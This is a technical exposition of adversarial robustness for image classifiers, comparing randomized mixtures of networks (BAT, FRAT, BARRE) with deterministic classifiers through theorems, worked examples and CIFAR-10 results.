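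Classifiers with parallel boundaries are at the other extreme. Suppose each member outputs 1 between −r and r on a line, with a different r for each. To fool a member on an input of class 0, the attacker must push the input into that member's interval. Pushing it into a narrow interval also puts it inside all the wider ones. Likewise, pushing an input of class 1 out of a wide interval takes it out of the narrower ones. So if the attacker can fool two members separately, one change can fool both. The gap is zero everywhere, and the mixture's risk is the average of its members' risks.

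The same reasoning works whenever the regions that the classifiers label 1 are nested. The threshold classifiers of any one randomized classifier have nested regions, so mixing them does not lower the risk.

### Four points in a plane

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example in which a mixture of two linear classifiers beats every linear classifier. The data consist of four points, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The first classifier, f₁, outputs +1 at a point (u, v) when

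$$0.825u+0.565v+0.537>0.$$

The second classifier, f₂, is the mirror image of the first, with −0.825 in place of 0.825. The table shows whether each classifier is right after the worst allowed change to the input.

| Point | Class | Share of data | f₁ | f₂ | Error of even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | ½ | Right | Right | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | −1 | ⅙ | Right | Wrong | ½ |
| (2.7, 1.1) | −1 | ⅙ | Wrong | Right | ½ |
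| (0, −2) | −1 | ⅙ | Wrong | Wrong | ½ |
| Adversarial risk | | | ⅓ | ⅓ | ¼ |

The improvement comes entirely from the point at (0, −2). Both boundaries are 0.59 away from it, so the attacker can cross either one. Crossing both at once would take a move of 1.05, just over the budget. The gap there is ½, and the point makes up a sixth of the data, so the expected gap is 1/12. Subtracting this from the members' average risk of ⅓ gives the mixture's risk of ¼.

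No linear classifier has a risk below ⅓. To do better, it would have to withstand attacks at (0, 1), which holds half the data, and at two of the other three points. Those two can't be (−2.7, 1.1) and (2.7, 1.1). If a straight boundary has both of them on its −1 side, the point halfway between them is on that side too, and the attacker can move the +1 input at (0, 1) to that point, which is only 0.1 away. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the distances to the boundary to rule out the two remaining combinations.

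The deterministic rule that outputs +1 only when both f₁ and f₂ do has a risk of 0, lower than the mixture's ¼. One of the two classifiers always outputs −1 near (−2.7, 1.1), the other always does near (2.7, 1.1), and no allowed change at (0, −2) makes both output +1. The rule that outputs +1 when either classifier does has a risk of ½. The mixture's risk is the average of these two risks, as the threshold theorem requires. Randomizing therefore helps here only if the owner can't run both classifiers on the same input or must use a single straight boundary.

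### Mixing two classifiers

For two members, Dbouk and Shanbhag sort all inputs into five configurations. In the table, q is the probability of running the first member.

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Mixture's error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both with one change | p₁ | the larger of q and 1 − q |
| Fool both members with one change | p₂ | 1 |
| Fool only the first member | p₃ | q |
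| Fool only the second member | p₄ | 1 − q |
| Fool neither member | p₅ | 0 |

The inputs in the first row are in a matching-penny configuration. Multiplying each share by its error and adding up gives the mixture's risk,

$$R(q)=p_1\max(q,1-q)+p_2+p_3\,q+p_4(1-q).$$

As q goes from 0 to 1, this formula traces two straight lines that meet at q = ½. Write R₁ and R₂ for the members' own risks, whose difference R₁ − R₂ equals p₃ − p₄. The slope is R₁ − R₂ − p₁ below ½ and R₁ − R₂ + p₁ above it. If p₁ is larger than the difference between the two risks, the first slope is negative and the second is positive, so the risk is lowest at q = ½. It is then

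$$R(\tfrac12)=\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2-p_1).$$

If p₁ is no larger than the difference, the owner can't do better than to run the better member every time.

For example, suppose the members have risks of 0.50 and 0.54, and 10% of inputs are in a matching-penny configuration. This is more than the difference of 0.04, so an even mixture is best, with a risk of

$$\tfrac12\,(0.50+0.54-0.10)=0.47.$$

Running the better member 90% of the time would give a risk of 0.494, losing most of the benefit. If the second member had a risk of 0.62, the difference between the members' risks would be 0.12 and an even mixture would have a risk of 0.51, so the owner should use only the first member.

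If mixing two classifiers lowers the risk at all, equal weights are the only optimum, even when one classifier is better than the other. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that their result may seem counterintuitive. The members' risks therefore determine whether to mix, but not in what proportions.

Pinot and colleagues' theorem gives the first classifier more than half the weight because their game penalizes attacks. Without that penalty, attackers would still target the second classifier even if it had only a small probability of being run.

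### Finding the best weights for larger mixtures

With more members, each change the attacker could make to an input still fools some set of them, and its success rate is the sum of their weights. The attacker chooses the change with the highest sum. This maximum is a convex function of the weights, and so is its average over inputs. An owner who adjusts the weights step by step therefore can't get stuck at a point that is best only among nearby weights.

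With three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag show that it is enough to compare ten sets of weights:

- each member alone (three sets)
- each pair with equal weights (three sets)
- one member with weight ½ and the other two with ¼ each (three sets)
- all three with equal weights (one set)

For larger mixtures, they use a method similar to Meunier and colleagues', in which the owner repeatedly attacks the current mixture and lowers the weights of the members that err most. If the step size in round t is proportional to 1/t, the best risk found so far converges to the minimum. The proven bound on the error falls only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so it is a weak guarantee of how good the weights are after a few rounds.

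As with Meunier and colleagues' method, the hard part is finding the best attack in every round. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*. They considered an attacker who chooses at random among several attacks and wants to force a given expected loss on every classifier in a set, which would force at least the same loss on any mixture of the classifiers. They proved that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard. They also translated the question into a form that general-purpose solvers can handle, and used this translation to verify several ensembles of neural networks for image classification.

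### How low the risk can go

The members' individual risks limit how good a mixture can be, even if nothing else is known about them. If the risks in increasing order are R₁, …, R_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that any mixture's risk R(q) satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k}\ \le\ R(q)\ \le\ R_M.$$

In an even mixture of any k members, at least one member has a risk of R_k or more. On every input where the attacker can fool that member, the mixture errs with probability at least 1/k, so the mixture's risk is at least R_k/k. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that unequal weights can't bring the risk below the smallest value of R_k/k either, which gives the lower bound. They also show that for any list of risks, there are classifiers and data for which a mixture attains this bound.

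In the example with risks of 0.50 and 0.54, the bound is 0.27, far below the 0.47 that the mixture achieves. Reaching 0.27 would require every input on which the attacker can fool the first member to be in a matching-penny configuration. The bound also shows that adding a second member with more than twice the first one's risk never lowers the risk.

According to the upper bound, a mixture's risk is never higher than that of its worst member. An ensemble that adds up its members' scores has no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear classifiers and two inputs of the same class. On each input, one classifier is right by a small margin and the other is wrong by a margin three times as large, so the combined score is wrong on both inputs and the ensemble has a risk of 1. If the inputs are equally common and the adversary's budget is too small to change either member's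 labels, each member has a risk of ½, and so does any mixture of the two. The ensemble fails because it adds scores, not because it is deterministic, since a deterministic rule that outputs the correct class when either member does would get both inputs right.

### A ceiling on BAT's accuracy

These results show, without an attack on the whole mixture, that the accuracy first measured for BAT mixtures was impossible. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 mixture ran its first member about 90% of the time. That member had a robust accuracy of 45.66% under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, so its true risk was at least 0.543.

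An attacker could ignore the second member and use the changes that fool the first. On 54.3% of the images, the mixture would then be right at most 10% of the time. Even if it were always right on the others, its accuracy would be at most

$$0.457\times 1+0.543\times 0.1=0.511.$$

The second member's robust accuracy was 0.00%, so the attacker could fool it on every image by targeting it directly. A better strategy is therefore to target the first member on the images where this works and the second member on the rest. The mixture's accuracy is then at most

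$$0.457\times 0.9+0.543\times 0.1=0.465.$$

Adaptive PGD had given 61.10%, almost 15 points above this ceiling. The ceiling is less than one point above the 45.66% of the first member alone, so this mixture could hardly have been worthwhile even if its members' vulnerabilities had been perfectly arranged.

When one of two classifiers in a mixture has a risk of 1, the mixture's risk is at least ½ or the other classifier's risk, whichever is smaller. For this mixture the smaller value is ½, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% with any choice of weights.

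The 50% limit on the SVHN mixture comes from the same bound, since ARC had reduced the first classifier's accuracy to 49.01% and the second's to zero.

In Pinot and colleagues' original mixture, the first member had a robust accuracy of 46% and ran 80% of the time. An attack on that member alone would limit the mixture's robust accuracy to at most 57%, which is consistent with the reported 55%. But if the second member was as easy to fool as those in the 2022 experiments, the limit falls to 48%, below the reported figure.

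Another warning sign was that, under adaptive PGD, robust accuracy appeared to peak only at a weight of about 0.9 on the first member. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out in their 2023 paper that this is impossible for two classifiers, because a unique optimum that uses both must be an even mixture. The measured curve therefore can't be the mixture's true robust accuracy.

If the first of M members has risk R₁ and the attacker can always fool the others, the mixture's risk is at least the smaller of R₁ and 1/M. The mixture can therefore have a lower risk than its first member only if M is at least 1/R₁. Dbouk and Shanbhag state that BAT violates this condition, but that is true of only some of the mixtures, because one with two members violates it only if R₁ is below ½. The table uses the risks they measured with PGD on CIFAR-10 in 2022.

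| First member | Norm | R₁ | 1/R₁ | Does a two-member mixture violate the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | ℓ∞ | 0.543 | 1.84 | No |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.483 | 2.07 | Yes |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ℓ∞ | 0.481 | 2.08 | Yes |
| ResNet-20 | ℓ2 | 0.376 | 2.66 | Yes |

The true risks may be higher than those measured with PGD, and the two middle rows are close enough to ½ that a stronger attack might change the answer. For the ResNet-20 mixture with the ℓ∞ budget, the condition doesn't rule out a benefit, but the two-member theorem shows that one is unlikely. The members' risks differ by 0.457, so mixing helps only if more than 45.7% of images are in a matching-penny configuration. All of these must be among the 54.3% on which the attacker can fool the first member, so about five in six of those would have to qualify. Even if all of them did, the best mixture would weight the two members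 equally and have an accuracy of 50%.

### Why the gap is usually small

Dbouk and Shanbhag say that matching-penny inputs are hard to create in practice because, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, a change designed to fool one network often fools others too.

An attacker can look for one change that fools both members, so preventing transfer isn't enough to create a gap. Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular boundaries, each at distance d from an input. The shortest move across one boundary doesn't bring the input closer to the other, so attacks don't transfer. But a diagonal move of length √2·d reaches both boundaries. The input is in a matching-penny configuration only if d is between about 0.71ε and ε. If several members have perpendicular boundaries at distance ε/2, one change can fool four of them. Mixing therefore gives the least protection on the inputs that are easiest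 to attack.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's task can be even easier. The budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so altering some pixels doesn't reduce how far the attacker can alter others. If two linear classifiers use different pixels, the attacker can make the most damaging change against both classifiers at once. A matching-penny configuration arises only if fooling the two classifiers requires moving some of the same pixels in opposite directions. Neural networks aren't linear, so these calculations are only a rough guide for them.

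Measurements on real networks also suggest a small gap. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five ResNet-20 networks separately on CIFAR-10. Under ARC, the networks had an average robust accuracy of 42.1%, and their mixture scored 45.8%. By the identity, the expected gap was about 3.7 percentage points. The true gap may be smaller, because a mixture is harder to attack than a single network, so ARC may have missed more changes that would have fooled the mixture. The lower bound would have allowed an accuracy of about 88% if the networks had the same individual risks but ideally arranged vulnerabilities.

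Training members to be vulnerable to different changes can widen the gap without producing a good mixture. The three DVERGE networks had almost no robust accuracy individually, and their mixture scored 14.88% under ARC. The measured gap was therefore about 15 points, four times that of the five adversarially trained networks. But the mixture did far worse than one adversarially trained network, because its members' average risk was close to 1.

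Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest training methods that explicitly maximize the matching-penny gap. The DVERGE result shows why such a method would also need to keep the members' own risks low. By the identity, a change in training that widens the expected gap by one point lowers the mixture's risk only if it raises the members' average risk by less than one point.

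## Why more than two classes can require randomization

The threshold theorem holds only for two classes, because its proof relies on a single move being the attacker's best against every threshold classifier. With three or more classes, there may be no such move, because the attacker may be able to make an input look like a second class by moving it one way and like a third by moving it another way. A randomized classifier can then have a lower risk than any deterministic one.

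### Three points of three classes

Suppose the data consist of three equally likely points in a plane, one each from classes A, B and C. They form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The midpoint of each side is 0.95 from both ends, so the attacker can move any two of the points to the same place. But the attacker can't bring all three together, because even the centre of the triangle is 1.10 from each corner.

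A deterministic classifier gives only one label at the midpoint between A and B, so the attacker can fool it on at least one of them. The same holds for the other two pairs. The classifier can therefore withstand attacks on at most one of the three points, so its adversarial risk is at least ⅔, which is the risk of a rule that always outputs A.

A randomized classifier can do better. It outputs a point's class at inputs that the attacker can reach only from that point. At inputs that the attacker can reach from two of the points, the classifier outputs each of their classes with probability ½. The attacker can then force an error with probability ½ on each point, so the risk is ½.

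No classifier has a lower risk. Let a, b and c be the lowest probabilities of a correct label that the attacker can force on the three points. At the midpoint between A and B, the probabilities of the labels A and B add up to at most 1, so a + b can't exceed 1. The other two midpoints give similar limits:

$$a+b\le 1,\qquad b+c\le 1,\qquad a+c\le 1.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3. The robust accuracy is the average of a, b and c, so it is at most ½.

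The optimal classifier is an even mixture of two deterministic ones that work like rock-paper-scissors. Where the attacker can bring two points together, the first chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the second makes the opposite choices. Each has a risk of 1 on its own, because the attacker can move every point to a place where the classifier outputs the wrong class. But no single move fools both classifiers, so all three points are in a matching-penny configuration. The three constant classifiers each have a risk of ⅔, the lowest a deterministic classifier can have here, but mixing them doesn't reduce it.

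The advantage of randomizing exists only for a narrow range of budgets.

| Budget | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomized risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.95 to just under 1.10 | ⅔ | ½ |
| 1.10 or more | ⅔ | ⅔ |

With a budget of 1.10, the attacker can move all three points to the centre. The probabilities of the three labels add up to 1 there, so the robust accuracy is at most ⅓.

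*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) independently construct this kind of example. The second paper also gives the lowest risks when the points aren't equally common. If the most common point holds a share p of the data, the lowest deterministic risk is 1 − p, and the lowest randomized risk is the smaller of 1 − p and ½. With shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the two risks are 0.6 and 0.5. If one point holds half the data or more, always outputting its class is optimal.

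A blurred version of the triangle example used 1,000 points per class, drawn from three round clouds centred 3 units from the origin. The test compared the lowest possible risk with the risk of the better of two deterministic rules, one that always gives the same label and one that divides the plane into three sectors. For the tighter clouds, the better rule was optimal up to a budget of about 2.5 but not beyond. This roughly matches the triangle example, which predicts a gap once the attacker can bring two centres together, at a budget of 2.6 if the centres are evenly spaced. Other deterministic rules might have closed part of the gap beyond that point.

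### Choosing which points to protect

In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extended the analysis from the triangle to any data with finitely many points. They used the conflict graph, a representation from Dai and colleagues' paper. It links two points if they belong to different classes and are at most 2ε apart, which is close enough for the attacker to move both to the same point.

A deterministic classifier protects a point if it gives the correct label at every input the attacker can reach from that point. It can't protect both points in a linked pair, but it can protect any set of points with no links between them by outputting the class of whichever one is within ε of the input. If several are within ε, they all have the same class, because otherwise they would be linked. Finding the best deterministic classifier therefore means finding the unlinked set that holds the largest share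 of the data. This is a form of set packing, a standard problem in combinatorics.

A randomized classifier can protect a point partially. Let qᵢ be the lowest probability of a correct label that the attacker can force on point i, and wᵢ the point's share of the data. If the attacker can bring a group of points of different classes to a single input, their values of q add up to at most 1, for the same reason as in the triangle. The highest robust accuracy is then

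$$\max_{q}\ \sum_i w_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in e} q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every such group } e,$$

with each qᵢ between 0 and 1. This is the fractional version of set packing. Requiring every qᵢ to be 0 or 1 gives the deterministic version.

The formula is exact because, for any values of q that satisfy the limits, some classifier achieves them. At each input, the owner finds the points within ε and sets each class's probability to the highest q among the nearby points of that class. The points with these highest values form one of the groups, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The owner can assign any remainder to any class.

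These results consider every possible classifier, so any gap between the best randomized and best deterministic classifiers doesn't come from limiting which classifiers are allowed. The results require the data to have finitely many points. The fractional problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently if there aren't too many groups. The whole-number problem is NP-hard in general with more than two classes, so the best randomized classifier can be easier to find than the best deterministic one.

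### Two classes and odd rings

With two classes, every link joins a point of class 0 to a point of class 1, so the graph is bipartite. In a bipartite graph, the fractional and whole-number optima are equal. To see why, suppose we have any allowed values of q and draw a number α at random between 0 and 1. We then select the class 1 points whose q is greater than α and the class 0 points whose q is greater than 1 − α. No link can have both ends selected, because their q values would add up to more than the allowed maximum of 1. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect every selected point.

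The threshold theorem can also be applied to data points. Each point is selected with probability equal to its q, so the selection contains, on average, the same share of the data as the randomized classifier gets right. At least one α therefore selects at least that share.

The argument can't work for the triangle. Each of its three points has q = ½, so a random selection would have to include each point half the time, or 1.5 points on average, but no deterministic classifier protects more than one.

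A ring with an odd number of points also gives randomized classifiers an advantage over deterministic ones. Suppose five equally likely points are at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The attacker can bring neighbours together, but all other pairs are about 3.1 apart, which is too far. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give each of their five points its own class, but three classes are enough, for instance A, B, A, B, C around the ring. A deterministic classifier can protect two points that aren't neighbours but never three, so its lowest possible risk is ⅗. A randomized classifier can protect every point with probability ½, for a risk of ½, which is 1/10 lower.

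In a ring with an even number of points, a deterministic classifier can protect every second point, so there is no gap. Two classes can form only even rings, because the classes have to alternate. In an odd ring of n equally likely points, the gap is 1/(2n), so it shrinks as the ring gets longer and is 1/14 for seven points.

### When a gap is possible

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for a given set of points, randomization helps for at least some choice of the points' shares of the data if and only if the set contains one of three structures:

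- **An uncovered clique:** three or more points that the attacker can bring together in pairs but not all at once, as in the triangle.
- **An odd hole:** a ring with an odd number of points, five or more, in which only neighbours have links.
- **An odd anti-hole:** an odd ring of five or more points in which every pair has a link except neighbours.

Without uncovered cliques, the limits on q are that the values in each clique, or fully linked group, add up to at most 1. A graph without odd holes or odd anti-holes is called perfect. By a known theorem, an optimal q with whole-number values always exists under these limits if the graph is perfect.

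In the third structure, an anti-hole, the points can be arranged in a ring so that each is linked to every other point except its two neighbours. With seven equally likely points, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two, because it can't protect two linked points, and its risk is therefore at least 5/7. At most three points are all linked to one another, so a randomized classifier can protect every point with probability ⅓, for a risk of ⅔.

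The gap depends on each point's share of the data as well as on the structure. A triangle in which one point holds half the data contains an uncovered clique but has no gap. A computer can check for the three structures in polynomial time, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no fast method is known. They conjecture that no necessary and sufficient condition for a gap can be checked quickly unless P equals NP.

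Under an ℓ∞ budget, uncovered cliques can't occur. If every two images in a group differ by at most 2ε in each pixel, then an image with each pixel set halfway between the group's lowest and highest values is within ε of them all, so the attacker can bring the whole group together. The triangle therefore can't arise under the ℓ∞ attacks used in most of the experiments on BAT. Odd holes and anti-holes remain possible, but a gap requires at least five points.

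### How large the gap can be

In Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' simplest construction, each of K classes has one point, and every two points are √2 apart. With a budget of 1/√2 (about 0.71), the attacker can move any two points to the same place, but not any three. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one point, so its risk is at least 1 − 1/K, while the best randomized classifier has a risk of ½. With ten classes, the lowest possible risks are 0.9 for a deterministic classifier and 0.5 for a randomized one, and the gap approaches ½ as the number of classes grows.

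The gap shrinks quickly as the budget increases. At a budget of 0.82, the attacker can move any three points to the same place, and the lowest randomized risk rises to ⅔. With ten classes, the gap disappears at 0.95, when the attacker can move all ten points to the same place.

A second construction works under ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2 budgets and allows several points per class. It begins with a triangle-free conflict graph, such as the five-point ring, and repeatedly joins six copies of the graph by a method that Chung, Cleve and Dagum published in 1993. Each round multiplies the number of points by six, but the largest set that a deterministic classifier can protect grows at most fourfold. The larger graph still has no triangles, so a randomized classifier can protect every point with probability ½.

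Four rounds starting from the ring give 6,480 points, and any deterministic classifier protects fewer than 8% of them. The gap is again close to ½. But the proof places the points in a space with at least as many dimensions as points, so it gives little indication of how often such arrangements occur in real data.

Any randomized classifier can be made deterministic by always outputting its most probable label. For any data and any number of classes, this at most doubles the adversarial risk. If an attacker can fool the deterministic classifier by altering an input, the randomized classifier gives the correct label a probability of at most ½ on the altered input, so it errs there with probability at least ½. Because risk can't exceed 1, the gap between the two risks is at most ½.

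For a mixture, the deterministic classifier in this argument is a voting ensemble that outputs the label with the most weight. If the mixture's risk is 0.1, the ensemble's is at most 0.2. Randomizing can therefore help a lot when the lowest possible risk is high, but it can't reduce a high deterministic risk to a very low one if the owner can use any classifier.

### Data with infinitely many points

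García Trillos and colleagues prove that there is no duality gap and describe the best attack. Their results cover both finite and continuous data, and every measurable randomized classifier. Meunier and colleagues also prove that there is no duality gap, but for mixtures drawn from a given family.

The defender responds to an attack by outputting the most common class at each location, so the robust accuracy is the fraction of all the data that belongs to the most common class at its location. The attacker tries to keep this fraction low by mixing different classes as evenly as possible. In the triangle, the attacker sends half the data at each corner to each of the two nearest midpoints. Each midpoint receives a sixth of all the data from each of two classes, and the defender can classify only one of the two correctly. The accuracy over the three midpoints is therefore 3 × ⅙ = ½.

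García Trillos and colleagues prove that an optimal attack always exists and the attacker can build it from groups of at most K points, where K is the number of classes. Choosing the groups is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which means matching several distributions at the lowest total cost. Pydi and Jog's pairing of inputs from two classes is the simplest case.

Proving that an optimal classifier exists is harder. García Trillos and colleagues construct one from a solution to the transport problem and its dual, but they have to assume that the result is measurable, which is guaranteed only when the data are finite. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, García Trillos and the same two coauthors later showed that measurable solutions exist for the standard attacker with a fixed budget. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' 2023 paper lists the multiclass results as extensions of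 two-class theorems about deterministic classifiers, but the triangle example shows that with more than two classes, an optimal classifier may have to be randomized.

### Do image sets contain such configurations?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' 2025 paper is purely theoretical. The most relevant image evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who treated the training images of the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as finite data. They considered only ℓ2 attacks.

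For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they calculated a lower bound on the best randomized risk and an upper bound on the best deterministic risk. If the two are close, randomizing can't help much. Finding the exact randomized optimum for ten classes would require checking groups of up to ten images, so they stopped at groups of two, three or four. Even then, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, groups of three took almost three hours, and groups of four did not finish within a day. For the upper bound, they drew images at random and protected each one that came up before any image linked to it.

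The two bounds nearly coincided at small budgets. They diverged sharply once the budget reached about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the upper bound becoming loose, so it isn't evidence of a real gap. They expect little difference between deterministic and randomized classifiers at the budgets people use in practice.

Pinot and colleagues' typical ℓ2 budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.4 to 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.8 can move two images to the same point only if they are at most 1.6 apart. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. Dai and colleagues report that the lowest possible risk on the CIFAR-10 training images is 0 even with a budget of 2. Some deterministic classifier must then also have a risk of 0, so randomization cannot improve on it.

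But the training images are only a sample, and a larger sample contains more conflicts. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 with a budget of 3, the lowest possible risk was 0.088 with 1,000 images per digit and 0.110 with the full training set. The risk for all the digits people might write could be higher still. The measurements also don't show how often odd holes and anti-holes occur under ℓ∞ budgets.

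Trained networks are far from these optima. Dai and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. At an attack budget where the lowest possible risk was close to 0, the network's error under attack on its own training images stayed at about 0.6. A mixture of trained networks that beats a single one at such budgets probably does so because training produces poor deterministic classifiers, since the number of classes does not prevent a good one from existing.

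## Mixtures trained and tested against the stronger attack

BAT's second network was not trained against attacks on itself, so BAT's failure is weak evidence about mixtures whose members are all robust. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag, who had broken BAT the year before, published a training method called BARRE. Its mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by 3 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, even under ARC. But training several networks separately and drawing one at random achieves most of that gain.

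### Training the networks and the weights in turn

Meunier and colleagues had already tried to train a whole mixture in 2021. At each step, their method picks one network at random, attacks a batch of images with adaptive PGD aimed at the current mixture, and adjusts that network to label the attacked images correctly. After about 50 updates per network, it holds the networks fixed and makes 25 updates to the mixture weights, which shift toward the networks that do best on attacked images.

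They trained mixtures of two to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Every mixture scored just over one point higher than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on untouched images. A ResNet-18 needs about 14 times the computation of the ResNet-20 used in most of the tests on BAT, and training a mixture took about four times as long as training a single network for two members, eight times for three and twelve times for four. Because training required so much computation, they ran each setup only twice and kept the better run, and they cautioned that precise conclusions were hard to draw.

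The final test used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and five restarts. This is a demanding test for a single network, but for mixtures the attack averaged the members' losses, which can produce a change to the input that fools no member. ARC did not yet exist, so a one-point gain measured this way is weak evidence.

Another of their results shows that a weaker attack can be misleading. They used PGD with 20 steps to decide which version of a mixture to keep during training. For a mixture of five networks, the version from epoch 198, near the end of training, did best against this attack. Under AutoPGD, however, its robust accuracy was 45.3%, lower than the 47.6% of the version from epoch 101.

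### FRAT

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* introduced a method called Fully Randomized Adversarial Training, or FRAT, at the AAAI conference in 2023. It updates all the networks and their weights in every round. Each network first takes a training step on attacked images. If member j has weight w_j and an average loss of L_j on those images, its new weight is

$$w_j\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w_j\,e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta L_k}},$$

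where η sets the speed of the change. With η = 1, two equally weighted members with losses of 1.0 and 1.2 would get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The attack is PGD with some random noise added at each step. The attacker therefore randomizes too, and favours damaging changes without always choosing the worst one.

The paper proves that an idealized form of FRAT, with infinitely many classifiers spread over every possible setting of the parameters, converges to a mixed Nash equilibrium. The proven rate of convergence holds only if the parameters hardly move, so nearly all the improvement has to come from changing the classifiers' weights in the mixture. In practice, FRAT has two to four networks and has to improve them by training. The proof also requires a smooth loss, which rules out the 0–1 loss.

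The paper compares FRAT with earlier methods by running AutoPGD either with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, or with DLR, a loss that compares the raw score of the correct label with those of the highest-scoring wrong labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "both" counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under both versions of the attack.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, DLR | CIFAR-10, both | CIFAR-100, both |
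|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| BAT | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Method of Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 24.2 |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 23.9 |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 |

BAT looks 3.6 points better than the single network under one loss and 2.9 points worse under the other. A third group has thus found that BAT does worse than a single network, and it did so without ARC. In this re-run, the method of Meunier and colleagues lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 but kept a one-point lead on CIFAR-100.

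FRAT with four networks leads the single network by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Each training step took about 4.4 times as long on CIFAR-10. The attacks were adapted versions of AutoPGD, and the paper does not report scores under ARC. Changing the loss alone lowered BAT's score by 8 points, so a lead of about 2 points could easily depend on the attack.

FRAT also did well on points in a plane, where it mixed 20 linear classifiers and had a large lead over the other methods once the budget exceeded 2.5. The attack tried 1,000 random positions for each point and kept the one with the highest logistic loss. Even a thorough search of this kind could choose a position that was close to several boundaries but crossed none of them. Meunier and colleagues had avoided this problem in their test in a plane by choosing the position that caused the most errors.

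### How BARRE trains a mixture

BARRE stands for Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag build the mixture one network at a time:

1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy it to make the second network, and give both the same weight.
3. Attack each batch of training images with adaptive PGD aimed at the whole mixture, including the new network. Adjust only the new network to label the attacked images correctly.
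4. Every ten epochs, recompute the weights that give the mixture the lowest risk on the training images.
5. After 100 epochs, freeze the new network, copy it to start the next one, and repeat.

Step 3 is the important difference from BAT. Pinot and colleagues had suggested extending BAT to more than two networks by training each new network in the ordinary way on images that fool the mixture built so far. Every network after the first would then have the same weakness as BAT's second network.

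In BARRE, the new network starts as a copy of a robust one, and the attack targets it throughout training. At first, any change that fools one network also fools the other. As the new network learns to withstand those changes, the attack has to search for others, including ones that exploit the new network's own weaknesses. In the ResNet-20 mixture on CIFAR-10, the second member alone reached 41.18% robust accuracy, compared with 0.00% for BAT's second member in the 2022 tests.

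In the two-member formula from the section on mixing a given set of classifiers, an even mixture has a risk of (R₁ + R₂ − p₁)/2, where p₁ is the share of matching-penny inputs. Training the second network against the whole mixture is meant to lower this risk by raising p₁ while keeping R₂ low.

Step 4 can always put all the weight on the first network, so the mixture is never worse than that network on the training images if the attack is exact. Only a test can show whether the mixture is better on new images.

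BARRE trains against adaptive PGD, even though that attack had given misleading results for BAT. Dbouk and Shanbhag also trained a second ResNet-20 against ARC. The resulting mixture was more accurate on untouched images and much more robust to attack on the training images, but much more vulnerable on test images. They suspect that what a network learns from ARC's changes does not generalize well. A weaker attack can therefore be better for training even though it is unsuitable for the final test.

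### Scores under ARC

For the tests, Dbouk and Shanbhag made ARC slightly stronger. The original version attacks the members in order of their probabilities, which can favour some members when all are equally likely. The new version attacks them in random order. This lowered the measured accuracy of equally weighted mixtures by another 0.7 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.

They compared BARRE with two simpler ways to get a mixture. One is to adversarially train several networks separately from different random starting weights. The other is to draw at random from the members of a voting ensemble trained with MRBoost, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the same 2022 paper that broke BAT. All the mixtures share the same first network, which is also the single-network baseline. The ResNet-18 mixtures have four members and the others have five. MobileNetV1 is intermediate in size. The table gives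 robust accuracy in percent for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Images | Network | Single network | Separate training | MRBoost, drawn at random | BARRE | Share of BARRE's gain matched by separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 46.66 | 47.35 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 48.91 | 49.91 | 91% |
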